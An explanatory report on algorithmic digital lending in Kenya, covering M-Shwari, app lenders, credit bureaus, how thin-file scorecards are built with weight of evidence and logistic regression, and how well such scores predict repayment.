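# Algorithmic digital credit in Kenya and its lessons for AI where records are sparse

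## What is digital credit in Kenya, and why are its records thin?

Digital credit is a small, unsecured, short-term loan that a borrower requests, receives and repays by phone, usually with no human involved in the decision. In Kenya it took off in November 2012, when the phone company Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa (now NCBA) launched M-Shwari, a combined savings and loan account. *How M-Shwari Works* (Cook and McKay, 2015) reports 20.6 million M-Shwari loans to 2.8 million people by the end of 2014. For many customers, M-Shwari was their first bank account. The bank lent to them based on a score it computed from their use of the phone network.

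Kenya is therefore an early and unusually large case of automated decisions in a thin-data setting, where most people have few reliable records of the kind a model needs. A person with few such records has a "thin file". Millions of Kenyans gained access to credit through these decisions, and lenders later reported millions of them as defaulters, many over very small sums. Anyone who plans to use AI on people with sparse records can learn from what happened, but needs to understand the details of the Kenyan market first.

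### Mobile money

Mobile money is an electronic balance tied to a phone number. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits the balance. She can send the money to another number, pay a bill, or turn it back into cash at any agent. M-Pesa, which Safaricom started in 2007, runs from a menu on the SIM card, so it works on a cheap phone without internet access. Cook and McKay reported that by 2015, 68 percent of the population used it, through more than 80,000 agents.

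This network removed most of the costs that make tiny loans unprofitable for a lender. The bank needed no branches and handled no cash. Safaricom had already checked the customer's national identity card when she registered her SIM, and the bank reused those details, so most people could open an M-Shwari account in less than a minute. To borrow, a customer also had to match an entry in the government's population register, and 96 percent of accounts did. Safaricom supplied the customers, their identity data and their history of airtime purchases and M-Pesa use, while the bank supplied the capital and absorbed the losses from unpaid loans.

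### A loan from request to credit bureau

Under the 2015 terms, a customer first deposited at least one shilling, then chose "check loan limit" from the menu and entered her PIN. A text message gave her a limit or told her that the request had failed. Some people qualified at once. Others first had to build up deposits, use M-Pesa for at least six months or correct their identity details. The bank did not tell customers these requirements and kept changing them as it revised the scoring, so people had to guess what they were. A customer could request any amount from KSh 100 up to her limit, which could be no higher than KSh 100,000, and the money arrived in her M-Pesa account. She could have only one loan at a time.

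She agreed to all this by accepting nine pages of terms that the bank published only on a website, although most customers had no internet access. The terms allowed the bank to receive her phone data and to send her repayment record to a credit reference bureau, a licensed company that collects such records from lenders and sells reports and scores.

The price was a single "facilitation fee" of 7.5 percent. On KSh 1,000, then about 11 US dollars, the fee was KSh 75 for 30 days. That is 90 percent a year as simple interest over twelve such periods, or about 138 percent (1.075^12 − 1) if the borrower rolls each fee into the next loan. The yearly rate may matter little to someone who borrows once, and KSh 75 may be a fair price for getting through a bad week. But the fee did not shrink with early repayment, so a trader who repaid after ten days still paid KSh 75, a simple yearly rate of about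 274 percent. Borrowers also paid the standard M-Pesa charge to withdraw the loan as cash.

If the borrower did not pay, the loan followed a fixed schedule. The sums below assume that the second fee applied to the whole unpaid balance, including the first fee.

| Days since payout | What happened to an unpaid KSh 1,000 loan |
|---|---|
| 30 | The borrower owed KSh 1,075. |
| 31 | The bank renewed the loan for a month and added a second 7.5 percent fee, which brought the debt to about KSh 1,156. It sent a first warning about the credit bureau. |
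| 60 | The renewed loan fell due. A borrower who still did not pay lost access to Okoa Jahazi, Safaricom's small airtime advance. |
| 62 | The bank took any money in her M-Shwari savings and sent a second warning. |
| 90 | The bank sent a final warning. |
| 120 | The bank reported her to the bureau and wrote the loan off, but went on pursuing payment. |

Her M-Pesa balance stayed out of the bank's reach unless she consented, and her phone line kept working.

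The calendar also shows why "default" needs a definition each time it appears. The bank reported that 2.2 percent of its portfolio was nonperforming at 90 days. It counted those days from payout, so the loans were 60 days past their first due date, whereas many lenders count 90 days from the due date. Cook and McKay suggested that for a 30-day loan, an even shorter measure would show more accurately who pays on time. The bank tracked one internally but did not publish it.

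### Three kinds of lender

M-Shwari is one of several bank products that run on Safaricom's network. KCB, another large Kenyan bank, offers a similar loan called KCB M-Pesa. Fuliza is an overdraft that covers the gap when a customer's M-Pesa balance falls short of a payment. The next money to reach the account repays it. The lenders for all of these products are banks, so the Central Bank of Kenya already supervised them when the products appeared.

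App lenders such as Tala and Branch, both from California, lend through an app that the borrower downloads and allows to read certain data on her phone. The loan arrives through M-Pesa. These companies hold no deposits and for years needed no licence. The law now calls licensed non-bank lenders of this kind digital credit providers. Although these lenders are popularly called "loan apps", many work through short dialling codes that open a text menu on any phone. Most of their loans are below KSh 20,000 and run for between one week and two months, according to Sacco Review's *Digital lenders overtake microfinance banks with ksh 76.8bn in June 2025*, which drew on the Central Bank's stability report. Some lenders also finance school fees, businesses and asset purchases.

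The government also began lending by phone in late 2022, through the Hustler Fund. A government minister said the fund had lent KSh 90 billion to 28 million borrowers, according to Capital FM's *Hustler Fund disbursements hit Sh90bn as repeat borrowing, savings rise* (2026). The number of borrowers is close to Kenya's whole adult population, so it probably includes some people several times, once for each of the fund's products they used. The fund was paying out about KSh 50 million a day, much less than the banks lend.

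### How much the non-bank lenders have lent

The Central Bank's supervision report for 2025 is the best official measure of the licensed non-bank market. According to Capital FM's *CBK* (2026), these lenders' outstanding loans rose from KSh 55.2 billion at the end of 2024 to KSh 110.1 billion at the end of 2025, and their active loan accounts rose from 3.9 million to 6.74 million. Some of this growth probably comes from companies that were already lending but entered the statistics only when they got a licence. The number of licensed lenders rose from 85 at the end of 2023 to 195 at the end of 2025.

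News outlets have disagreed about whether the average loan grew. Capital FM called its size "broadly unchanged", while Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341* reported a 17.4 percent rise from KSh 13,917. Dividing the total outstanding by the number of accounts gives about KSh 16,335, which supports Business Daily's figure.

More recent totals come from the Central Bank's licensing announcements and need careful reading. The July 2026 release, *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (Central Bank of Kenya, 2026), reported that lenders "had granted" 8.37 million loans worth KSh 150.56 billion by May. This almost certainly means loans still outstanding, though the wording suggests everything they had ever lent. *Kenyans Borrowed Ksh. 109.8 Billion via Digital Lenders in 2025* (Wanjala, 2026) treated a figure of the same kind as eleven months of new lending, but that figure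 nearly equals the outstanding stock that the supervision report gave one month later.

Read this way, the series is consistent. It starts at KSh 76.8 billion for June 2025, reported in *CBK licenses 27 more Digital Credit Providers, raising total to 153* (Odeny, 2025). *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (The Rio Times, 2026) gives KSh 153.8 billion for June 2026 and credits the figure to the Central Bank. That is about twice the June 2025 figure and falls between the totals for May and August. The August total appears in *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (Capital FM, 2026), which quotes the regulator.

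| Date | Value (KSh billion) | Loans (million) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 76.8 | 5.5 | Odeny |
| November 2025 | 109.8 | 6.6 | Wanjala |
| December 2025 | 110.1 | 6.74 | Capital FM |
| May 2026 | 150.56 | 8.37 | Central Bank of Kenya |
| June 2026 | 153.8 | not given | The Rio Times |
| August 2026 | 165.1 | 9.6 | Capital FM |

The Central Bank of Kenya had licensed 227 digital lenders as of its April 2026 release, *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers*, and 252 as of its July release. The 29 more that Capital FM reported on 1 October bring the total to 281.

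### Banks still make most of the loans

Banks make most of Kenya's digital loans, although apps attract most of the attention. In *Kenya's credit market landscape*, Gwer, Juma, Getenga and colleagues (2024) analysed records from 2019 to 2023 at Creditinfo, one of the country's three credit bureaus. Over that period, lenders reported about 270 million new digital loans, worth KSh 1,512 billion, and 7.8 million loans of other kinds, worth KSh 8,282 billion. Banks accounted for over 90 percent of the digital loans by number and by value. In 2023 they made 59.2 million of the 60.4 million digital loans.

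The 90 percent share for banks is based only on what lenders reported. In April 2020 the Central Bank stopped unregulated digital lenders from sending records to the bureaus, and by the time of the study it had licensed so few digital credit providers that Gwer and colleagues left the whole category out. The banks' true share in those years was therefore lower, by an unknown amount.

The banks' own figures suggest that they were still ahead in 2025. NCBA lent KSh 1.35 trillion digitally in Kenya that year, or KSh 3.7 billion a day, according to TechTrendsKE's *NCBA Leans on Digital Loans as Mobile Credit Scales Across Its Business* (2026). M-Shwari, the product that started digital credit in Kenya, made up only KSh 96 billion of this. Amadala (2026) reported from KCB's group accounts that the bank was lending about KSh 1.5 billion a day by mobile phone.

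These sums are not directly comparable with the non-bank lenders' KSh 110.1 billion, because the banks' figures add up every loan made in a year, while the KSh 110.1 billion is the amount owed on one day. The difference is large when loans last a month. M-Shwari had lent 277 million dollars by the end of 2014, when borrowers owed less than 18 million of it. If the non-bank lenders' loans turned over once a month through 2025, with an average outstanding balance of about KSh 83 billion, they would have lent roughly KSh 1 trillion in the year, against about KSh 1.9 trillion for NCBA and KCB together. The monthly turnover is a guess, and the true figure could be well above or below it, but on this estimate the non-bank lenders are a much bigger part of the market than in the bureau records.

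The bureau's totals are also hard to reconcile with the banks'. Creditinfo's records for 2023 show KSh 265 billion of digital lending by all banks, about a fifth of what NCBA alone reported two years later. Ordinary growth is unlikely to explain the gap. Overdrafts are a likelier reason, because a customer who overdraws by a few hundred shillings several times a week adds to the bank's yearly total each time.

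### Credit bureaus and thin files

Credit bureaus tell lenders how a new applicant has repaid other lenders. When a lender reports that a borrower is not repaying, the bureau adds a negative listing to her file. Many Kenyans call this blacklisting. When she pays as agreed, the lender can report that too, and her score improves. Kenyan bureaus may keep a record for up to five years. If a defaulter settles the debt, its status changes to "paid", but the late payment stays on file.

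In 2012, lenders could learn almost nothing about most Kenyans from this credit reporting system. It had opened only in July 2010, with a single bureau and 42 commercial banks that shared only negative data, so a customer who had repaid every bank loan on time left no trace. Nor did the system record loans from savings groups, shopkeepers or relatives, which a great many people relied on. Even in 2021, a national survey cited by Gwer and colleagues found that 13 percent of bank customers had borrowed from their bank, while 55 percent of members of informal groups had borrowed from their group. A lender who found an empty file in 2012 therefore couldn't tell whether the applicant was a careful borrower, a reckless one, or someone who had never borrowed.

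Banks, microfinance banks, savings cooperatives and licensed digital lenders must now report both good and bad repayment to all three credit bureaus, and must report mobile loans daily or as they happen. Creditinfo's files covered 7.5 million borrowers in 2019 and 11.4 million in 2023. Around ten million people a year had at least one digital loan in those files, and about one million had a loan of any other kind, so most Kenyans with a credit history have only digital loans in it. Coverage is uneven, with 6 million men and 4.3 million women borrowing in an average year.

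Cook and McKay found that M-Shwari's early adopters were more likely than other Kenyans to live in towns, be above the poverty line and already have a bank account, so they were not the people with the fewest records. Poorer customers had joined M-Pesa later, and the same seemed to be happening with M-Shwari.

Many of these people did have a phone. A market trader with no record at the credit bureau might have had five years of M-Pesa transfers and airtime purchases on Safaricom's computers. Safaricom had kept that history to run its phone and payments business, and nobody had yet established how well it could substitute for a record of repaid loans.

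## How do lenders score people with no credit history?

To score someone with no credit history, a lender needs information about her and the same kind of information about earlier customers whose repayment it already knows. It can then check how many of the earlier customers who resemble her repaid. In 2012, the Commercial Bank of Africa got the information from Safaricom's phone and M-Pesa histories. Earlier customers were harder to find because nobody had yet borrowed through M-Shwari.

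### M-Shwari's first scorecard

Cook and McKay report that the bank behind M-Shwari built its first scorecard using Safaricom's data on which customers had repaid Okoa Jahazi, its airtime advance. A scorecard assigns points to each fact about an applicant and adds them up to a score. This one covered airtime purchases, use of airtime credit, M-Pesa activity and length of time as a Safaricom customer, and the bank weighted each variable by how well it predicted repayment. The total determined whether a new applicant got a credit limit. The bank assumed that people who repay a small airtime advance will also repay a month-long cash loan, but it could not check this until it had lent.

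For *M-Shwari* (2013), McCaffrey, Obiero and Mugweru interviewed some of the service's first customers within months of its launch. Once an applicant had been on M-Pesa for six months, the algorithm reportedly used her M-Pesa, voice and data use, loyalty points, regular M-Shwari savings and repayment of earlier M-Shwari loans. Savings and repayment records build up only after a customer joins, so they mostly affected later loan limits. The maximum loan was then KSh 20,000, but the average was about KSh 1,000, and only one interviewee was approved for more than KSh 2,500.

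In the first few months, 6.1 percent of lending was nonperforming at 90 days. Once the bank had made enough M-Shwari loans, it built a second scorecard from their repayment records. Cook and McKay report that this reduced nonperforming loans by 2.0 percent, by which they probably mean percentage points.

The bank still knew little about the people it turned away, so it ran an experiment with FSD Kenya, a trust that works on access to finance, to test a new scorecard on poor customers whom the existing one would have rejected. As a group, these customers were twice as risky, but some extra indicators identified a safer subset large enough for the bank to offer credit limits to another million customers. It began using the new scorecard in December 2014.

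### Expert scorecards

Most new lenders have no records of airtime advances to learn from. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) draws on nine months of 2025 that Mwesigwa spent in Nairobi, following four startups that build scoring systems and interviewing 30 people in lending, data science and policy. One interviewee, a data scientist who had worked at a large bank when credit scoring was new there, said that a lender without repayment data writes an "expert scorecard", for which experienced credit officers and risk analysts list the traits they associate with good and bad borrowers and give points to each. He called this guesswork, "but expert guesswork".

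A loan officer might start by guessing, awarding 30 points for five years on the same phone number and subtracting 25 for frequent betting. The lender has no evidence yet that the betting penalty should be 25 points rather than 10 or zero. It makes small loans based on these guesses, sees who repays, and then replaces the guesses with weights calculated from the results.

The guesses can be badly wrong. The largest of the four startups, which the study calls Moonshot, began with a simple model based on the total money flowing through a customer's accounts over six months and how much the outflows varied. The team was sure that anyone who moved KSh 1.5 million would repay a loan of KSh 500. One staff member recalled that about 20 percent of borrowers repaid. He concluded that people who moved a lot of money did not mind the small penalties, and that they often owed five or six lenders and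 chose whom to pay first. The team had measured customers' ability to repay, which was a poor guide to their willingness. It later added surveys and focus groups to learn how borrowers think.

### Checking who the applicant is

Digital credit providers must by law verify an applicant's identity before they lend, according to The Star's *Digital lenders tighten verification as CBK rules bite* (2026), which reported that Tala was asking its customers to complete their details.

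*Digital credit audit report* (Gwer, Odero and Totolo, 2019) gives the fullest account of what lenders ask for. Nine research assistants with different borrowing histories tried to sign up for 110 digital credit products and succeeded with 64. Most lenders wanted a phone number, name, email address and identity card or passport number. Some also asked about income and employment, and a few required a social media account. Most lenders then checked these answers against details held by the phone company.

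Some lenders also check the handset. Moonshot is suspicious of a phone that has sent 20 loan applications in ten days from four different numbers. This catches some fraud but can also count against people who share a phone, as many low-income Kenyans do.

### Rebuilding an M-Pesa history from text messages

Banks that work with Safaricom get a customer's M-Pesa records directly. The terms of Timiza, a Barclays Bank product, authorised Safaricom to pass on the customer's identity details and M-Pesa use. Other lenders have not had this access. At a 2025 workshop in Nairobi on sharing financial data, which Mwesigwa and colleagues describe, participants blamed Safaricom's control of payment data for the lack of progress. Representatives of banks and phone companies there argued against sharing records they had paid to collect.

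App lenders get around this by using the copy of these records on the customer's own phone. M-Pesa texts her after every transaction with the amount, the other party, the time and her new balance. Banks send similar alerts. If she lets a loan app read her messages, its software picks out the financial ones, extracts these details, sorts each payment into a category and adds everything up by week or month. This gives the lender an approximate M-Pesa statement without Safaricom supplying one. One startup's chief executive said she could produce a full customer report in 20 minutes, and that in the United States she would have built the same system to read email receipts.

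The sorting depends on local knowledge. A Kenyan contractor's team labelled 50,000 messages for a Silicon Valley startup that wanted to lend in Kenya. The startup's list of labels included times, names, amounts and utilities, and the team suggested adding sports betting and food. At Moonshot, an employee spent four hours reading transactions one by one to work out how people earned and spent their money.

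The transaction records that lenders rebuild from a borrower's text messages have gaps. A bank product manager told Mwesigwa and colleagues that these records were not fully accurate, although they let banks compete with Safaricom's partners. Deleted messages or a new phone would leave holes, and a trader who sells for cash generates few texts. According to an audit by Gwer and colleagues, one Kenyan lender reported that its loans were up to 250 percent larger when it used scores bought from Safaricom instead of its own data. The larger loans are evidence that the lender trusted Safaricom's scores much more, but they don't show how accurate those scores were.

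Lending apps most often asked for access to messages, call logs, contacts and location. Some would not complete registration unless customers let them read their messages. Some lenders later used contact lists to pressure debtors.

### Choosing the features

Before a lender can score a statement, it must be converted into a short list of numbers that data scientists call features, such as average weekly income, the number of days with a transaction, and spending on betting. One startup gave Mwesigwa and colleagues a data set with more than 80,000 rows and over 260 features, but practitioners told them that a finished model usually has fewer than 20. A Moonshot employee dismissed claims of thousands of features as a "PR exercise".

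Lenders have good statistical reasons to use a short list of features. Income last month, two months ago and three months ago tend to rise and fall together, so a model that includes all three cannot separate their effects, and their weights may swing widely when the lender adds new data. A new lender also has data on few defaults. If it has seen 300 defaults and tries 260 features, some will seem to predict default by chance. The lender also has to check each feature by hand, because a change in the wording of M-Pesa's messages could break it without anyone noticing.

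Deciding how to score betting takes judgement. Lenders usually treat it as a bad sign, and heavy gamblers do default more often. But so many young Kenyans bet that a strict penalty would exclude a large share of them. Moonshot found another feature that let it account for betting without distorting its results, and asked the researchers not to name that feature.

### The score

A data scientist at one of Kenya's largest banks told Mwesigwa and colleagues that banks normally use logistic regression with binning. Binning divides each feature into ranges and treats everyone in a range alike. Logistic regression then combines the ranges into a probability of repayment.

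Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans, of which 8,000 were repaid. The numbers in this example are invented. The lender sorts the borrowers by how many days they used M-Pesa in the month before applying.

| Days with an M-Pesa transaction | Repaid | Defaulted | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1,200 | 600 | −0.69 |
| 6 to 15 | 2,800 | 800 | −0.13 |
| 16 or more | 4,000 | 600 | +0.51 |

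The last column gives the weight of evidence, which is the natural logarithm of a range's share of all repayers divided by its share of all defaulters. The lowest range holds 15 percent of everyone who repaid (1,200 of 8,000) and 30 percent of everyone who defaulted (600 of 2,000), so its weight of evidence is ln(0.15/0.30) = −0.69. A negative number means that the range holds a larger share of the defaulters than of the repayers.

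Binning, which groups a feature's values into ranges, suits borrowers with little credit history. Missing records can have their own bin, so the lender can measure how people without a bureau file repaid instead of treating them as bad borrowers. Binning also works for features that stop helping beyond a certain level, as cash flow did at Moonshot.

The lender now calculates

z = b₀ + b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … + bₖwₖ

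where each w is the weight of evidence for the range the applicant falls into on one feature, and k is the number of features. The regression chooses the b values that best fit the past loans. They reduce double counting when features overlap. The probability that the applicant repays is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Take Achieng, who sells vegetables for cash and has never borrowed from a lender. She has used M-Pesa for six years but made or received payments on only four days last month. She placed two small bets and bought airtime nine times.

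| Feature | Achieng's range | w | b | b × w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (b₀) | | | | +1.39 |
| Days with an M-Pesa transaction | 0 to 5 | −0.69 | 0.8 | −0.55 |
| Years on M-Pesa | 2 or more | +0.40 | 0.9 | +0.36 |
| Bets in the last month | 1 to 3 | −0.50 | 0.7 | −0.35 |
| Airtime purchases in the last month | 6 or more | +0.20 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| **Total (z)** | | | | **+0.95** |

Her probability of repaying is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.95)), or about 72 percent. Multiplying the last column by 100 gives whole-number points. The result looks like an expert scorecard, but its points come from past repayments.

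If Achieng's customers paid her by M-Pesa on 20 days a month, the first feature would add 0.41 instead of subtracting 0.55. Her z would be 1.91 and her predicted probability of repaying 87 percent. Her stall and income would be the same, and her score would rise only because her sales now left a record.

### From the score to the first limit

Traditionally, a lender sets a cut-off and refuses everyone below it. At M-Shwari's 7.5 percent fee, a loan of KSh 1,000 earns KSh 75 if the borrower repays and loses KSh 1,000 if she pays nothing. If p is the probability of repayment, then ignoring all other costs, the lender breaks even when p × 75 = (1 − p) × 1,000, so p is about 93 percent. Achieng's probability is 72 percent, so the lender should expect to lose about KSh 226 and should refuse her a single loan of this size.

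Moonshot used to sort customers into "will default" and "won't default", but now it varies the size of the loan. One of its staff described two customers who could each afford KSh 20,000, one of whom seemed less likely to pay. That customer starts with a smaller limit, which rises if her behaviour improves. Some lenders' first limits are as low as 80 US cents.

This can make sense because a borrower who repays becomes a customer with a record. On a first loan of KSh 300, the lender's expected loss on Achieng is about KSh 68. Suppose that people who repay their first loan borrow again and repay later loans 98 percent of the time. Each later loan of KSh 1,000 then earns the lender about KSh 53 on average, so two such loans to each returning customer more than cover the losses on the first round. A bank product manager told Mwesigwa and colleagues that reliable repeat customers pay for the new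 ones who default.

The score is usually only part of the decision. A data scientist at another large bank said that its final score is 85 percent credit bureau score and 15 percent the bank's own score. The bank then checks what the customer can afford, and will comfortably lend KSh 1,000 to someone who can afford KSh 1,500. This formula does little for someone with no bureau record, since most of the score depends on one.

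Initial credit limits were small. In an audit by Gwer and colleagues, 39 lenders gave a limit immediately after registration, and most of these limits were below KSh 2,500. The highest, KSh 16,000, came from a bank where the research assistant already had an account.

### Later limits

So far, the lender has given Achieng an application score, which predicts repayment by a customer it has never seen repay. After a few loans, it can switch to a behavioural score, which relies mainly on her record with that lender. That record might include how many loans she has repaid, how many days late she was and whether her borrowing is growing. Behavioural scores separate good borrowers from bad ones much better than application scores do.

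They also need more upkeep. The largest banks keep a separate scorecard for each product. One of these banks has at least 25 models and updates its behavioural models every month, because customers' habits change and the old weights no longer fit. Moonshot has at least 15 models, mostly behavioural, for loans that run from seven days to two years. It updates them less often and relies more on its understanding of how borrowers think.

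Borrowers can find it hard to predict when their limits will rise. M-Shwari told customers that repaying early might raise their limits. In 2013, McCaffrey and colleagues found customers whose limits had not changed even though they had saved more, or had borrowed a little and repaid it. The bank refused further loans to some of them. Others moved money in and out of their accounts to see what would happen.

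Repaying a small loan does not prove that a customer can afford a larger one. TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to prove borrowers can repay before approving loans* reported that lenders raise limits based on repayment history without fully checking whether the customer can take on more debt. A draft consumer protection framework from March 2026 would require lenders to check each customer's income, expenses and existing debts, and to keep a record of the check. Digital credit providers already have a legal duty to assess ability to repay, according to The Star, but the draft would apply one rule to banks, fintech companies and mobile money providers. It also covers increases to existing limits, according to wording quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Borrowers face fresh stricter checks before loan limit increases*. If regulators adopt it, a good behavioural score will no longer be enough to justify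 a bigger loan.

### What lenders disclose

Lenders usually say what kinds of data they collect, but not how much each kind affects a credit score. Gwer and colleagues read the privacy terms of 23 lenders. Fourteen had a separate privacy policy, and six of these were identical. The policies typically listed credit scoring, identity checks, analysis and marketing as uses of the data. One lender, mKey, reserved the right to use customers' data as it saw fit. Tala kept data after customers deleted the app.

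Lenders keep their scoring methods secret mainly because of competition and the risk that customers will game the score. Startups told Mwesigwa and colleagues little about their methods, citing confidentiality agreements, and when Moonshot launched a new score, it claimed to beat three rival scores but didn't name them. Customers who know the formula can try to game it. If Achieng learned that payment days count, she and a friend could send small sums back and forth, which would raise her score without making her any more able to repay.

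A lender using a scorecard like the one above could still easily give her a reason, because the largest negative number in her table comes from her few days of M-Pesa use. Kevin Mutiso, who chairs the lenders' association, argues in allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026) that every automated refusal should come with a plain explanation. He also wants lenders to ask the companies that sell scoring systems for a description of the training data, error rates for each group of customers, evidence of bias testing and a log that outsiders can audit. He would put a lighter burden on a three-variable scorecard, which a supervisor can read in an afternoon, than on a self-learning system that nobody can explain. Mutiso speaks for the lenders, who would benefit from lighter rules for simple models, but the distinction is real.

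### Machine learning and language models by 2026

The best official figures on newer methods come from the Central Bank of Kenya's early 2025 *Survey on Artificial Intelligence in the Banking Sector*, which covered 125 institutions as of the end of 2024. Half had adopted AI, including 66 percent of commercial banks and 43 percent of digital credit providers, but none of the three credit bureaus had. Among the adopters, 65 percent used it to assess credit risk, and 56 percent had taken steps to make their models explainable. According to *CBK Report Shows Kenyan Banks Are Quietly Turning Into Fintechs* (Sama, 2026), the central bank's annual report published in September 2026 still relied on this survey.

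TechTrendsKE's *How AI Credit Risk Scoring in Kenya Is Changing Who Gets Loans* reported that 80 percent of digital credit providers use AI for credit scoring, against 75 percent of microfinance banks and 45 percent of commercial banks. These percentages almost certainly cover only institutions that had adopted AI. On that reading, about 41 institutions, or a third of all respondents, use AI for credit scoring. The answers also depend on what each lender counts as AI. Some people call logistic regression machine learning and others call it ordinary statistics, so a lender that answered "no" may still decide every loan by formula.

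Language models seem to have changed scoring very little. In the survey, 68 percent of adopters used generative AI, but that figure covers all their operations, and the central bank's foreword links its use to efficiency. None of the scoring work that Mwesigwa and colleagues observed up to November 2025 used a language model. The startups used machine learning on phone data, and Moonshot's new score combined phone data with a credit bureau's records. The data scientist at the large bank was still fitting logistic regressions.

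The bigger change by 2026 was in the data that lenders want. TechCabal's *The age of lending to strangers is ending* (2026) argues that lenders expected clever models to make up for not knowing a borrower's income, and that this failed. It says a shop's sales or a worker's pay reveals more than how often someone charges her phone. Lenders are therefore moving towards customers whose earnings they can see, for instance through a marketplace or a payroll company. This may produce better loans, but it favours people who already have good records. Someone like Achieng, who is paid in cash, would still be hard to score.

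Safaricom is in a strong position if lenders come to rely on transaction histories, because it can already see much of what people earn and spend. It uses M-Pesa histories to set limits for consumer products such as Fuliza and plans to do the same for business loans, according to TechCabal's *M-PESA's next act begins where banks still fall short*. Its partners would supply the money, as with M-Shwari.

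## How well do the scores predict who repays?

A credit score is useful if people who go on to repay mostly get higher scores than people who default. Lenders usually measure this with the Gini coefficient. To calculate it, pair every repayer with every defaulter and count the share of pairs in which the repayer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Statisticians call this share the AUC, short for "area under the curve", and

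Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

In pairs of one repayer and one defaulter, random scores would rank the repayer higher half the time, which gives an AUC of 0.5 and a Gini of 0. A score that ranked every repayer above every defaulter would have a Gini of 1.

For example, the invented lender in the previous section sorted 10,000 borrowers by how many days they used M-Pesa. If it scored them on that alone, a repayer would be in a higher range than a defaulter in 45.5 percent of pairs and in the same range in 33.5 percent. Ties count as half, so the AUC would be 0.455 + 0.335/2, or about 0.62, and the Gini would be about 0.25.

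### A test on call records in South America

Björkegren and Grissen (2019), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, tested whether phone records alone could predict repayment. Their data came from a phone company in a middle-income South American country, not from Kenya. The company wanted to move prepaid customers to monthly bills, which meant giving them credit of about 30 dollars a month. It offered the switch to customers who used their phones enough, whatever their credit history, and 7,068 accepted. Eleven percent fell more than 15 days behind, which the company counted as default, and it cut off their service and reported them to the credit bureau.

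The company was deliberately lenient in order to learn which customers were risky. A lender normally sees repayment only by the people it approved, but here the researchers could also see whether people repaid when a stricter score would have refused them.

The researchers had the time, length and location of each call and text before the switch, typically for 16 weeks, but not the content. From these they computed about 5,500 features, such as whether a customer's calls were increasing and how regular her texting was. The individual features they highlighted were only weakly correlated with repayment (0.16 at most), so any predictive power had to come from combining many of them. They trained each model on four fifths of the customers and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth. They also trained on customers who switched early and tested on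 those who switched later. The Ginis below are converted from their AUCs.

| Data and model | Gini, same period | Gini, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau records, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Phone records, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Phone records, random forest | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Phone records, random forest comparing customers within the same week | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The first two phone models did much worse on later customers, probably because default rates changed from week to week and the models had partly learned the week in which each customer switched. The researchers therefore built models that compared only customers who had switched in the same week. These models scored lower at first but declined less on later customers. The later-period test was rough, since it used one split of the data and shorter phone histories, but a Gini of 0.2 to 0.3 is a safer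 estimate than 0.5 of how well the scores would have worked for a lender in practice.

The last model in the table had a Gini of only 0.23. Customers it placed in the riskiest fifth were 2.8 times as likely to default as those it placed in the safest fifth. If default rose evenly from one fifth to the next, about 6 percent of the safest fifth and 16 percent of the riskiest would have defaulted, so more than four in five of the riskiest customers would still have repaid.

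Ranking customers by phone records instead of credit bureau data gave the lender a modest gain. Among customers with a bureau file, 9.7 percent of the half ranked safer by bureau data defaulted, compared with 8.3 percent of the half ranked safer by phone records. The phone models worked about as well for the 1,025 customers with no bureau file. Of those who met the same standard as the safer half, 6.6 percent defaulted. Adding bureau data to the phone models barely improved them.

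The phone models beat the bureau partly because many of the bureau's files were thin and it had set the weights in its summary score by judgement, without fitting them to repayment data. The loan was also a phone bill, and losing a phone line may be a stronger reason to pay than anything an app lender can threaten. All the customers used their phones more than average, but when the researchers deleted records to imitate lighter users, the scores became less accurate only at around one dollar of spending a month. On the other hand, the data had no mobile-money or airtime purchases, which Kenyan lenders rely on and which might improve a score. The experiment is good evidence that phone behaviour helps predict repayment where bureau files are thin, but it doesn't show what Gini a Kenyan lender should expect on a month-long cash loan.

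### What Kenyan lenders report

The most direct figures for Kenya come from people who build and use the scores. A data scientist at one of the largest banks told Mwesigwa and colleagues that a decent application score has a Gini of at least 0.3, "because the data is scanty", and that a good behavioural score has a Gini of 0.6. A score with a Gini of 0.3 ranks a borrower who repays above one who defaults 65 times in 100, and a score with a Gini of 0.6 does so 80 times.

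A product lead with more than two decades in banking and telecoms said that if a lender uses an application score on the mass market in Kenya, 20 to 30 percent of borrowers will not pay, and that a good scorecard might reduce 20 percent to 15 or 10. He thought even Safaricom, with all its data, had the same trouble with new customers. Moonshot's first model, an early experiment, did far worse, with about 20 percent of borrowers repaying. Each of these figures is one person's estimate or recollection, and none came with a definition of default.

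Other default rates for Kenyan digital loans range from under 2 percent to about 40, largely because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | New negative listings in 2023 as a share of new loans at one bureau | Calculated from Gwer and colleagues |
| about 8 percent | The same listings as a share of that year's borrowers | Calculated from Gwer and colleagues |
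| 2.2 percent | Share of M-Shwari's portfolio unpaid 90 days after payout, 2014 | Cook and McKay |
| 20 to 30 percent | New mass-market borrowers who do not pay | Bank product lead |
| about 40 percent | Mobile loans not repaid across the industry | Manager at a phone company |
| 30 to 40 percent | Money lent digitally in 2024 that lenders wrote off | Lenders' association |

The first two rows count the same people. A borrower who takes five or six small loans in a year and defaults only on the last one counts as one default among several loans, so the default rate per loan is much lower than the rate per person. Both rows also leave out defaults below KSh 1,000, which lenders could no longer report.

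The last row comes from the Digital Financial Services Association of Kenya, quoted in allAfrica's *Kenya*, which compared it with a default rate of about 16.4 percent on commercial bank loans. The comparison is misleading because the bank figure is the share of outstanding loans in arrears, while the association's is a share of everything lent in a year. The association's figure is also hard to believe as an average. A lender that lost 30 percent of the money it lent would have to charge the borrowers who repaid a fee of about 43 percent to recover its capital. Some very expensive lenders may manage that, but the figure probably includes loans that borrowers repaid late.

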